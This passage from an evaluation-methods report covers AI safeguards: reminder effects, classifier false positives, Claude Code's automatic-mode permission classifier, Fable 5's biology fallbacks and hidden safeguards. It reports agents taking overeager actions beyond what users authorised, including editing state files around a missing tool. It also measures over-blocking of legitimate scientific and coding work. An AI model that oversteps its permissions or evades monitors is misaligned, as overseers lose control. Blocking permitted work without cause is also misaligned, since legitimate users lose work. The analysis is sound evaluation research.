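A model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, even with an identical prompt. Before the main test, the evaluator can run a sample of tasks twice without the reminder and count how many outcomes differ. That count gives a rough minimum for c. If an agent succeeded at random 80% of the time, whatever the task, 32% of outcomes would differ between two runs, and using the same tasks with and without the reminder would not reduce the number of runs needed.

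Running each task several times reduces this noise. If all the changes in outcome are random, running each task four times in each condition reduces the number of tasks needed from 800 to 200, while the number of runs stays at 800 per condition. Repeated runs are useful when good tasks are scarce, but 200 tasks cover fewer situations than 800. The analysis must treat each task as one observation, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

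Many published tests are too small to detect modest effects. In *LPS-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a description of common attacks to the system prompts of four open models and gave them 56 harmless tasks. The change in completion rate ranged from a drop of 8.9 percentage points on one model, or five tasks, to a rise of 3.6 on another. Even if the first model failed five tasks it had completed without the description and completed no new ones, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided, in either direction, about 6% of the time. Chen and colleagues may be right that the effect depends on the model, but this sample is too small to confirm it.

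A test that finds no difference should come with a confidence interval. If 800 tasks have the same success rate in both conditions, but 9% of them succeed in one and fail in the other, the 95% interval is about two percentage points either way. The reminder could still cause one additional failure in every 50 tasks, or 20,000 a day at a million tasks a day.

### Costs that coding tests miss

A coding score does not measure how a model treats the person it is working with. The most disputed example is a reminder Claude receives in long conversations. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5*, a Spanish-language page with the system prompt in English, describes this reminder in the January 18, 2026 version. Anthropic adds the reminder to the end of the user's message to help Claude remember its instructions. Claude should follow it when relevant and otherwise continue normally.

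In *The Long Conversation Problem*, Fitzgerald quotes the reminder from Claude's visible reasoning. The reminder instructed Claude not to begin replies with praise, to evaluate claims critically, and to look for signs of mania, psychosis or loss of contact with reality. Fitzgerald complains that it turned Claude from a collaborator into a critic partway through a conversation and made users feel watched. One user said that every long conversation became a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. In 2026 the user blog Codependent AI complained that many people were receiving them again.

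These complaints are good evidence that the reminder bothered some users, but they don't show how many it bothered or whether Claude's answers became less useful. Fitzgerald's article is an opinion piece, and people who disliked the change were more likely to write about it than people who didn't notice it.

The number of messages in a conversation is also a crude sign of whether someone is unwell. OpenAI's estimates suggest that very few ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The share may be higher among people who have very long conversations, but the mental-health instructions are probably irrelevant to most people whose conversations trigger them. Still, a model that has agreed with someone for hours may need a reminder to disagree. The user may resent a correction even when it is right, so user ratings alone cannot separate useful criticism from needless criticism.

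Fitzgerald argues that safeguards should work out of the user's sight. Hiding them would spare users from reading instructions that tell Claude to look for signs that they are ill, but it wouldn't undo any change in Claude's tone. It would also make the cause of such a change harder for users to identify and report.

The cause of another complaint is also hard to identify from outside. In 2026 many users reported that Claude was telling them to go to sleep, sometimes in the morning. The news site Noqta attributes this to wellbeing instructions in the system prompt and the long-conversation reminder, but does not prove the connection. It also quotes Sam McAllister, an Anthropic employee, who called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models, which suggests that training is at least partly responsible. Fortune (2026) reports another possible explanation, that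 Claude starts to wrap up when its context is nearly full, and says Anthropic needs to do more research to establish the cause.

An evaluator could test the reminder's role with an ablation. They would take a set of long conversations, stop each one where the reminder would first appear, and generate several replies with and without it. They would then continue each conversation for a few turns with a simulated user to see whether it drifts towards the reminder. Finally, they could count advice to sleep, unprompted remarks about mental health, and unsupported criticism in each condition.

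People should also judge which of two replies is more useful, without knowing which one followed a reminder. Detecting a 55% to 45% preference takes about 800 conversations, each judged once. Some of these conversations should include a user who is plainly wrong or shows signs of a crisis. The evaluator should score those conversations separately, so that justified disagreement counts as a benefit of the reminder.

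## Measuring wrongful blocks and downgrades

When a check blocks a request, the company has a record of it, which makes wrongful blocks easier to find than a small drop in the quality of work. But the record only shows that the request was blocked, so someone still has to decide whether it was harmless and work out what problems the block caused for the person who made it.

### Shadow mode before launch

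In shadow mode, a company runs a check on real traffic without enforcing its decisions, to see what the check would block before it affects users. Pal and colleagues describe how Uber does this with every new policy for the check on its customer service agents. The new policy runs on a sample of live requests while the old one still determines what users see. If the new policy does well, Uber enforces it in a limited rollout, and returns to the old policy if results get worse.

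Shadow mode measures how often a policy would block requests, but not how often its decisions are wrong. If the old policy blocks 1% of requests and the new one blocks 2%, the extra blocks could be attacks that the old policy missed, harmless requests, or both. To find out, Uber gives a stronger model the interaction and a description of the agent's job, but not the check's decision. Independent adjudicators then review the cases where that model and the check disagree, plus a sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Uber reports a false positive rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production.

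The block rate of a check that is already running also doesn't show how many of its blocks were correct. Anthropic cites the roughly 10% of sessions at Gusto in which automatic mode blocked something as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but that figure includes any sessions in which the block was wrong.

Shadow mode is less reliable for agents than for single requests. If a live check blocks an agent's action, the agent tries something else, and the rest of the session changes. In shadow mode the agent carries on, so any flags after the first come from a session that would have gone differently under a live check. The first flag in each session is therefore the most reliable one to count. Shadow mode also can't show how a block affects people, because it doesn't block anything.

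### Reviewing a random sample of flags

Once a check is running, the most efficient way to estimate its false positive rate is to have people review a random sample of its flags. Suppose a check flags 5,000 of a million requests, and reviewers find that 190 of 200 randomly chosen flags were wrong. That implies about 4,750 wrong flags in total. Nearly all of the million requests are harmless, so the false positive rate is about 0.475%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46% to 0.49%. A random sample of 200 requests from all traffic would probably have contained only about one flag.

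Disagreement about what counts as harmless can affect the measured rate more than sampling error does. If 40 of the 190 wrong flags are debatable, the rate could be anywhere from 0.375% to 0.475%. The effect is larger in Uber's test data, where some messages combine a legitimate request with one that is malicious or outside the agent's job. The check blocked 92% of these messages. The same decisions give a false positive rate of 3.6% if such messages should be blocked and 17.1% if they should be allowed.

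Reviewers may also tend to agree with a check if they know it flagged everything they are reading. Mixing in unflagged requests, without marking which are which, reduces this problem. The sample should also cover many accounts, because a few busy users can produce most of the flags. Uber limits how many examples come from any one source.

### Why appeals undercount

Users can also report wrongful blocks. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic asks people to use a "Send feedback" option if a block seems unrelated to the model's safeguards or keeps interrupting legitimate work. These reports are useful for discovering kinds of mistake that nobody at the company had thought of, but they are a poor way to count mistakes.

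To report a wrongful block, a user has to notice it, believe it was wrong, and think reporting it is worth the time. Many people will reword the request or accept the weaker model's answer. Others can't tell whether the block was a mistake. The classifiers on Fable 5 check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so text the user has never seen can trigger a block.

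If users report 2% of the 4,750 wrongful blocks in the example, the company receives 95 reports. Comparing groups by their reports can be even more misleading. Suppose biologists experience 3,000 wrongful blocks and report 1% of them, because most have given up complaining, while programmers experience 1,000 and report 5%. The company receives 30 reports from biologists and 50 from programmers, and might fix the programmers' smaller problem first.

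An evaluator can estimate the reporting rate by checking how many of the wrongful blocks in a random sample were reported. The reports also need review, since some come from people whose requests the check was right to block.

### How automatic mode decides

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's automatic mode in March 2026 to replace most approval prompts. Anthropic describes a sequence in which most actions never reach the classifier:

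1. Claude Code allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user's own narrow rules permit. It suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the classifier.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of subagents. The first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt.
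4. If the first stage flags the action, the second stage reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent why. It instructs the agent to look for a safer way to do the job, not a way round the block.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to approve something. It also tried removing the user's messages, and that version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

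Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions:

| | False positives, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised. On these figures, the second stage clears about 95% of the first stage's wrong flags, but also about 11% of its correct ones.

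The second stage sees only what the first stage has flagged, so it can never reduce the number of misses. The size of the increase is much less certain, because it amounts to five or six actions out of 52. (The 6.6% is not a whole number of actions, so Anthropic presumably averaged several runs.)

The 0.4% false positive rate comes from a larger sample, but all 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees. Engineers at other companies may use different tools and infrastructure. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it established that the roughly 40 blocked actions were harmless. If some were dangerous, the true rate is lower.

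### What makes a false block cheap

A false block in automatic mode usually leads to one retry. For example, if the classifier wrongly stops an agent from deleting a temporary folder outside the project, the agent might move the folder instead, or leave it alone and carry on with the task. If a retry takes 30 seconds and the classifier wrongly blocks one action in 250, false blocks add an average of 0.12 seconds per checked action.

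This depends on the agent having another way to do the job. If a user asks the agent to deploy a program and the classifier blocks the deployment itself, every retry is likely to fail too. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user to take over. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead, so a false block could waste a night's work.

Retries can also inflate the error count, because one misunderstanding can produce three false blocks. An evaluator should group consecutive blocks of the same step and record for each group whether the agent recovered by itself, had to ask the user, or abandoned part of the task.

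An agent that can easily find another way to do a task may choose a dangerous one. *Measuring the Permission Gate* includes a group of tasks in which the agent had to clean up old files without the usual command-line tool. The agent often edited the underlying state files instead, an exempt action, and the miss rate for those tasks was 92.9%. No block prompted these edits, but a blocked agent could respond the same way.

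### Why an independent test found far more errors

Those tasks belong to AmPermBench, the set of 128 deliberately ambiguous prompts behind the stress test described earlier. Its results look nothing like Anthropic's:

| | Anthropic, real actions | AmPermBench, all actions | AmPermBench, only actions the classifier checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.4% | 19.8% | 31.9% |
| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% | 70.3% |

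The 19.8% comes from BestHub's account of the experiment, and the study's abstract gives the other AmPermBench figures.

Edits inside the project, which are exempt, explain some of the difference. They made up about 37% of the actions on AmPermBench, and every dangerous one counted as a miss. These dangerous edits account for roughly 44% of all misses. But leaving out the exempt edits only reduces the miss rate to 70.3%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

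The most important difference is probably the choice of tasks. Most of a coding agent's everyday actions are plainly harmless and easy for a classifier to approve, whereas AmPermBench consists of borderline cases. The two false positive rates are compatible if few everyday actions are that ambiguous. If the classifier wrongly blocks 19.8% of such actions but only 0.4% of harmless actions overall, then at most about 2% of the employees' harmless actions could have been as ambiguous as those on AmPermBench.

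The dangerous actions differ too. Anthropic's 52 include only actions that someone noticed, and a classifier may be most likely to miss the ones that nobody noticed. On AmPermBench, a model labelled every action, with some human checking, so the dangerous actions include less obvious ones, but the labels depend on debatable judgements about what the user had authorised.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes the gap to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction", which seems right. Anthropic's figures are a better guide to everyday coding, while AmPermBench's are a better guide to vague requests about shared systems. The false positive rate on AmPermBench rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, so an engineer who looks after production systems should expect more false blocks than the average user.

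Both sets of figures predate changes that Anthropic announced in August. The classifier now receives a code repository's public or private status and checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. These changes should help with some ambiguous cases, but Anthropic has not published a new false positive rate for ordinary traffic.

### Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said this fallback would happen in less than 5% of sessions on average across all of these classifiers, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back.

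Anthropic started with such broad classifiers because dangerous and legitimate biology can look alike. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and someone planning an attack can describe the work as ordinary research. Anthropic's tests suggested that Fable 5 could give an attacker help they couldn't get elsewhere. Blocking nearly all biology let people in other fields use the model while the company refined the classifiers.

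A small test at seconds0.pages.dev shows that Fable 5's safeguards blocked questions in some subjects far more often than in others. The tester took 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in a public academic benchmark and gave all 120 to Fable 5. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, including all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. A difference as large as the one between high-school biology and virology would arise by chance about 10% of the time, but the difference between biology and mathematics is far too large to be chance.

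Anthropic's August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. For this update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution (its written rules) to describe harmless uses in more detail. Fable 5 could now answer most everyday questions about health and biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Claude Opus 5.

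The announcement gives no miss rate for either version of the classifier. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. Suppose the old classifier triggered 1,000 fallbacks, 50 of them on dangerous requests, and the new one triggers 150 on the same traffic. The new classifier might still catch all 50 dangerous requests, or only 30, and the reduction in fallbacks would be 85% either way. Anthropic published both error rates for automatic mode, so outsiders can see how many catches it gave up to reduce false positives, but they can't do the same for Fable 5's biology classifier.

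### How an average hides concentrated harm

Suppose a model has 1,000 users, each with ten sessions a week. Forty are biologists, four of whom study viruses. The table's figures are invented, but they are consistent with an average below 5% and an 85% cut in biologists' fallbacks.

| Group | Sessions a week | Sessions with a fallback, before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 virologists | 40 | 36 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
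| 36 other biologists | 360 | 324 (90%) | 18 (5%) |
| 960 other users | 9,600 | 96 (1%) | 96 (1%) |
| All users | 10,000 | 456 (4.6%) | 150 (1.5%) |

Before the update, the average fallback rate is 4.6%, but the rate among biologists is 90%. The update greatly lowers the rate for most biologists but does not change it for virologists, whose share of all fallbacks rises from 8% to 24%. A company that reported only the fall in the average from 4.6% to 1.5% would omit the fact that virologists are no better off.

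*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a similar pattern in Vals AI's scores for Fable 5. Vals AI scored the model twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every block counted as a failure. Counting blocks as failures lowered the model's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%.

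An evaluator should report false positives by subject and by type of user as well as overall. If the company doesn't know its users' occupations, it can rank accounts by how often the check blocks them and have reviewers check a sample of flags from the most affected 1%.

### What a block costs afterwards

The most obvious drawback of a fallback is a weaker answer. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares Fable 5's scores before and after Anthropic redeployed it on July 1 with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. On Mercor's software engineering benchmark, the model scored 54.8%, about ten points lower than in June but still above Opus 4.8's 45.3%.

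Nearly all of the loss came from diagnosing faults using the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores for connecting software systems fell by only two points, and scores on a separate benchmark of professional office work hardly changed. The new classifier is the likely cause, since a general decline in the model would probably have affected the other tasks too.

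How much users lose from a downgrade depends on the fallback model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored 61 on a general index of AI abilities, one point more than Fable 5 with fallback. Most people whose requests go to Opus 5 may therefore lose little. Biologists may lose more, since Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5.

One flag can also affect many answers. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on the fallback model until the user switches back, and switching back can trigger the classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. If a classifier wrongly flags the third of 30 messages and the user does nothing, the weaker model gives 28 answers, but the log contains only one false positive. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a similar arrangement, lasting about an hour, for customers who build on the company's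 models and turn on automatic fallback. An evaluator should count the downgraded answers as well as the flags.

Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own cache, so the fallback model also starts without the first model's cached work. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, storing a 100,000-token conversation in a new cache costs 50 cents, while rereading it from an existing one would cost 2 cents. Anthropic refunds the difference through a credit, except after a refusal by Claude Haiku 5.5. The credit doesn't restore Fable 5.1's earlier reasoning, which fallback models can't read. Anthropic's system removes that reasoning, and the weaker model has to continue without it.

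Customers also pay for some blocked requests. Anthropic charges for a request refused before any output if the classifier concerned biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's reasoning, but not if it concerned cybersecurity. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer pays for the input and the output up to that point. A fallback answer from a second model costs extra. On Fable 5.1, a biology request with 100,000 tokens of new text would cost $1.00 if it were refused before any output. Blocked requests also count towards the customer's usage limits.

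Anthropic says it charges for these refusals in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and only in categories where it has measured few false positives. That measurement depends on how it defines a false positive, and in describing Fable 5.1's safeguards, it defines them as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Blocking a virologist's harmless question doesn't count as a false positive under this definition, because the classifier is meant to block virology. If Anthropic uses the same definition for billing, scientists are paying for blocks on legitimate work that the company doesn't count as errors.

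### Testing a model behind its safeguards

Fable 5's classifiers also made the model hard for outsiders to evaluate. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its index fell back to Opus 4.8, and published a score that combines both models' results. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had done the work.

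Comparing pass rates by model doesn't show how much the fallbacks changed the overall score. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that went to Opus 4.8. But the second group contained more science tasks, and may have been harder or easier for any model. Measuring the effect would require running the blocked tasks on Fable 5 without its classifiers, which only Anthropic and a few approved organisations could do. Outside testers can still publish one score with fallbacks and one that counts blocks as failures, along with the test date, since Anthropic can adjust the classifiers at any time.

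The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, initially declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5. Anthropic had begun keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, and the foundation did not want to hand over its private test questions.

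## Tracking how users change their behaviour

Users who keep running into a check tend to change how they work. Most of these changes reduce the number of flags or prompts, so a check can seem to be improving while people are working around it or giving up.

### Six common responses

| Response | Effect on the check's figures | Where an evaluator can look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | Another flag if the new wording fails, none if it passes | A similar request from the same account soon after a block |
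| Splitting the task | More requests, each of which looks less risky | Several small requests on one subject |
| Dropping the task | Fewer flags | No further requests on that subject |
| Switching to another model or product | Fewer flags | Less activity from the account, or none |
| Granting blanket permission | Fewer prompts | A saved rule that allows a whole class of actions |
| Turning the check off | No flags or prompts in those sessions | The session's permission mode |

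None of these responses is always a bad sign. A biologist may reword a blocked request to give the classifier missing information about an experiment's purpose, while someone with harmful aims may reword one to disguise it. Both cases appear in the logs as a block followed by a similar request that passes, so reviewers have to read a sample of these pairs to tell them apart. Some switching is also intended, because OpenAI offers users under account-wide checking a model without the extra checks.

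Dropped tasks are the hardest change to detect. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a feature that exports account records. About a day later, the developer received an automated warning about cyber abuse. Neither the warning nor the reply to an appeal identified the prompt responsible, and the developer was unsure how to continue with ordinary work. A developer in that position might avoid anything to do with accounts or exports, and OpenAI's logs would not show the work they never requested. This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

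### Permission rules in Claude Code

Blanket permission is easier to count. Anthropic published these figures for Claude Code as of June 2026:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands (typed instructions that can run programs or delete files) without a prompt. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
- 62% of users had bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.
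- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

Many of the rules were very broad. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, which is nearly as permissive in practice. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they refer to all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, but if they refer only to users with a rule, about 24% of all users did.

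The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" just once, so it is a poor measure of how much work went unchecked. The session figure is more useful, although users can change the setting partway through a session. Some of those sessions may also have run in an isolated environment with nothing important to damage, where turning off the prompts is reasonable.

Anthropic presents the figures, along with users' high approval rate, as evidence that manual review had become a habit. That is plausible, since Gusto adopted automatic mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. But people may also grant more freedom as they come to trust the product. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about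 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more autonomy. The timing of the change could help separate the two causes. Annoyance is probably the reason if a user turns off prompts just after answering twenty of them, but probably not if they do so before seeing any.

The June figures reflect an earlier default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made automatic mode the default on every plan. Automatic mode ignores the broadest permission rules but leaves them in the user's settings, so they apply again if the user switches back to another mode.

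### How a stricter check can cover less risky work

A check that asks about more actions can end up covering fewer of the risky ones, because more people turn it off. Write c for the share of risky actions that the check's rules cover, and u for the share of risky actions that users take with the check off or under blanket permission. If the two are independent, the share of risky actions that the check examines is

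c × (1 − u)

The following numbers are invented.

| | Narrow set of prompts | Broad set of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions that the rules cover | 60% | 90% |
| Risky actions taken with prompts off | 10% | 50% |
| Risky actions that lead to a prompt | 54% | 45% |

Although the broad set covers more in principle, in practice it covers less than the narrow set. It would do better only if users took less than 40% of risky actions with prompts off.

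The share of users who turn off the prompts can be a poor estimate of u. If half the users turn them off, but those users take 80% of the risky actions, the broad set triggers prompts for only 18% of risky actions. This is realistic because people who run many shell commands see the most prompts and have the most to gain from stopping them.

A quarter of Claude Code sessions in June started with checks off. By the same reasoning, prompts could have reached at most about 75% of risky actions if those actions were spread evenly over sessions. If the sessions that started with checks off averaged twice as many risky actions as the others, the limit was about 60%.

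Anthropic hasn't published data on how the number of prompts affects how many people turn them off. A company could find out by randomly varying how many prompts users get for low-risk actions and recording how many users change their settings. Removing the off switch would keep u at zero within the product, but some users would take their risky work to a product with fewer checks.

### Why a falling flag rate is ambiguous

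Suppose a classifier flags 4,000 biology requests in one week in March and 2,000 in one week in June. The classifier may have improved, users may have learned to avoid it, or the affected users may have left. The invented figures below show how each explanation could produce the same fall.

| | March | June, if the check improved | June, if users learned to avoid it | June, if affected users left |
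|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology requests | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags from the current check | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flags from the March version in shadow mode | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Users flagged in March who are still active | | 90% | 90% | 45% |

Running the March version in shadow mode on June's traffic separates changes in the check from changes in its users. If the old version would still flag 4,000 requests, people are asking for much the same things, and the new version is flagging fewer of them. The new version may be better, or it may be missing more harm. If the old version's flags have halved too, the traffic has changed.

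The number of biology requests helps to distinguish avoidance from departure. If users disguise the subject of their requests, the number will fall even though the biologists are still there, so account activity is a useful second measure. A fall in flags can also mean that people with harmful aims have stopped trying, which is what the check is for. Reviewers can estimate how much of the fall is due to this by reading a sample of March's flags and seeing whether the harmful or the harmless requests have disappeared.

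Several measures help to separate these explanations:

- Retries after a block: the share of blocks that the same account follows with a similar request within, say, ten minutes, and the share of those retries that pass.
- Abandonment: the share of sessions that end immediately after a block, compared with similar sessions at the same point without one.
- Returns within a week: the share of blocked accounts that come back within seven days, compared with similar accounts that the check did not block.
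- Topic mix: the share of requests on each subject, as counted by a separate classifier that never blocks anything.
- Use of permissive modes: the share of sessions, and of risky actions, with the check off or under blanket permission.

If users exempt their riskiest actions from a check, flags per checked action will fall even though the work is just as dangerous. The rate across all actions will fall too, because the exempted actions produce no flags. An evaluator should therefore report the share of actions that were checked alongside the flag rate.

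### Comparing randomly assigned groups

People also abandon tasks, change subjects and stop using products for reasons unrelated to a check, so the most reliable way to isolate the check's effect is to assign users at random to different versions of it. The company should assign whole accounts rather than single requests, because someone blocked on Monday may word Tuesday's request differently. Removing a check on biological weapons for one group would be reckless, but the company can still compare two versions of the check or two ways of telling users about a block.

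Most accounts never encounter a given check, so including all of them can hide its effect. Suppose a check affects 1% of accounts and reduces the share of those accounts that return within a week from 80% to 75%. The earlier formula for comparing two groups gives a sample size of about 1,000 affected accounts per group, so an evaluator would need to enroll about 100,000 accounts in each. If the evaluator compared all accounts instead, the difference would shrink to 0.05 percentage points, and the test would need about 10 million accounts per group. The company can run the check in shadow mode in the group without it to identify the accounts it would have affected.

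In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) used a similar approach on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network. In the first of two trials, users entered the study only when they opened a discussion containing a comment that the platform's filter could hide. Nextdoor then randomly decided whether to hide such comments from them. Each trial covered 100,000 users, and the researchers compared how much each group's behaviour changed after users entered the study.

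Comparisons without random assignment are much weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that users on Team and Enterprise plans who turn on automatic mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than other users. But these users chose automatic mode themselves, and they may already have been more productive.

### What people do after a refusal

Researchers have sometimes studied refusals without running an experiment. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the fact that a language model may refuse one prompt and answer a nearly identical one. If chance decides which user gets the refusal, the difference in what users do next estimates its effect. Kireyev applied this to public chat logs from 15 models and measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first response.

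Thirteen combinations of model and traffic had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A simple comparison would have greatly exaggerated the effect for some models, because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the answer. With Koala, an open model, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but only about 3 points less likely once Kireyev accounted for the content of the prompts.

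Users who continued after a refusal were seldom satisfied. Of the messages that contained text, 58% repeated or reworded the refused request, and another 20% escalated to tactics meant to get round the refusal. A product team that counted every further message as engagement would therefore include many that showed frustration.

The effect also depends on who the users are. For the same version of GPT-4o, a refusal reduced continuation by 7.6 points in general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with more risky prompts. Both of Kireyev's data sources attract enthusiasts and testers, and the models date from 2023 to 2025, so these numbers are poor predictors of how users of a current coding agent would respond. They also cover only the next message in one conversation, and many of the refusals may have been correct.

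The method is harder to apply to a classifier that gives the same text the same score every time, because very little of what gets blocked then depends on chance. An evaluator could instead compare requests that scored just above the blocking threshold with those just below it, since they should be very similar apart from the block.

Evidence about repeated refusals is thinner. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations that stall when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word and the user escalates or gives up. But the users were simulated, and the researchers had programmed them to become more hostile in stages and end in fatigue or detachment, so the escalation is partly a result of the experiment's design.

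The wording of a refusal probably matters as well. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show that people would retry less or stay longer.

### Self-censorship and content moderation

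Self-censorship is difficult to measure because it consists of things people don't write. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, looked for it in 11.8 million moderation events on the discussion site Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They defined three responses to having a post removed:

- Self-censorship: the user posts much less afterwards. The researchers set the boundary at the largest 5% of declines in the general population, and scored users by how near they came to it.
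- Resistance: moderators remove an unusually high share of the user's later posts.
- Compliance: the user does neither.

Removals by bots were followed by less self-censorship and more compliance than removals by people or by shared moderator accounts. This is mildly encouraging for automated checks, but users weren't randomly assigned to a type of moderator. Bots may handle more trivial violations, and the study identified them only by words such as "bot" in their usernames. The definition of self-censorship is also very broad. Someone who posts once, has the post removed and never returns gets the highest possible score, even if they had planned to post only once.

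For an AI product, users who stop asking about one subject but remain active on others would be more informative than users who stop altogether. Someone who stops asking about chemistry after two blocks but still asks about history has probably reacted to the blocks, whereas someone who stops asking about everything may have finished a project.

Hidden moderation seems to affect behaviour much less. In the second Nextdoor trial, a filter reduced views of offensive posts by 95%, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change in how often people visited, what they posted or how much offensive content they created. In an earlier Facebook study by Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, removing a comment and notifying its author made the author less likely to post similar comments, while filtering comments without notice had no significant effect. Grüning and Katsaros suggest that the notice explains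 the difference, though removal also differs from filtering in other ways.

The Nextdoor result on offensive content is weaker than its sample size suggests. Users wrote so few offensive comments that the trials could reliably detect only changes of about half the average number or more, so they could easily have missed a 20% reduction.

### The dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguards

A hidden check may give users less reason to change their behaviour, but only if they don't know it exists. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the model's system card that one group of safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). These safeguards targeted requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but less effectively than it could. The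 methods included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the original card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic argued that the safeguards should be hidden because people can probe a visible check to learn what sets it off. Making a visible check robust enough to withstand this takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false positives, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

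Critics objected that users could not tell when they were getting a degraded answer. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that the researcher Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion", and that the policy analyst Dean Ball called the policy "secret sabotage". Some of the anger was about the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, an objection that applies equally to a visible check.

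The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguards visible, with flagged requests getting the same fallback as those about biology and cybersecurity. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Mowshowitz accepts the technical argument for secrecy but thinks the policy was still a serious mistake. A hidden check may degrade only 0.03% of answers, but if it makes users distrust 3% of them, it causes more disruption than a visible check that openly switches 0.3% of requests to a model that is still good. The 3% is hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how many users were suspicious. But the general point is sound, because an evaluator who counts only the affected requests will leave out the users who wonder whether theirs were affected.

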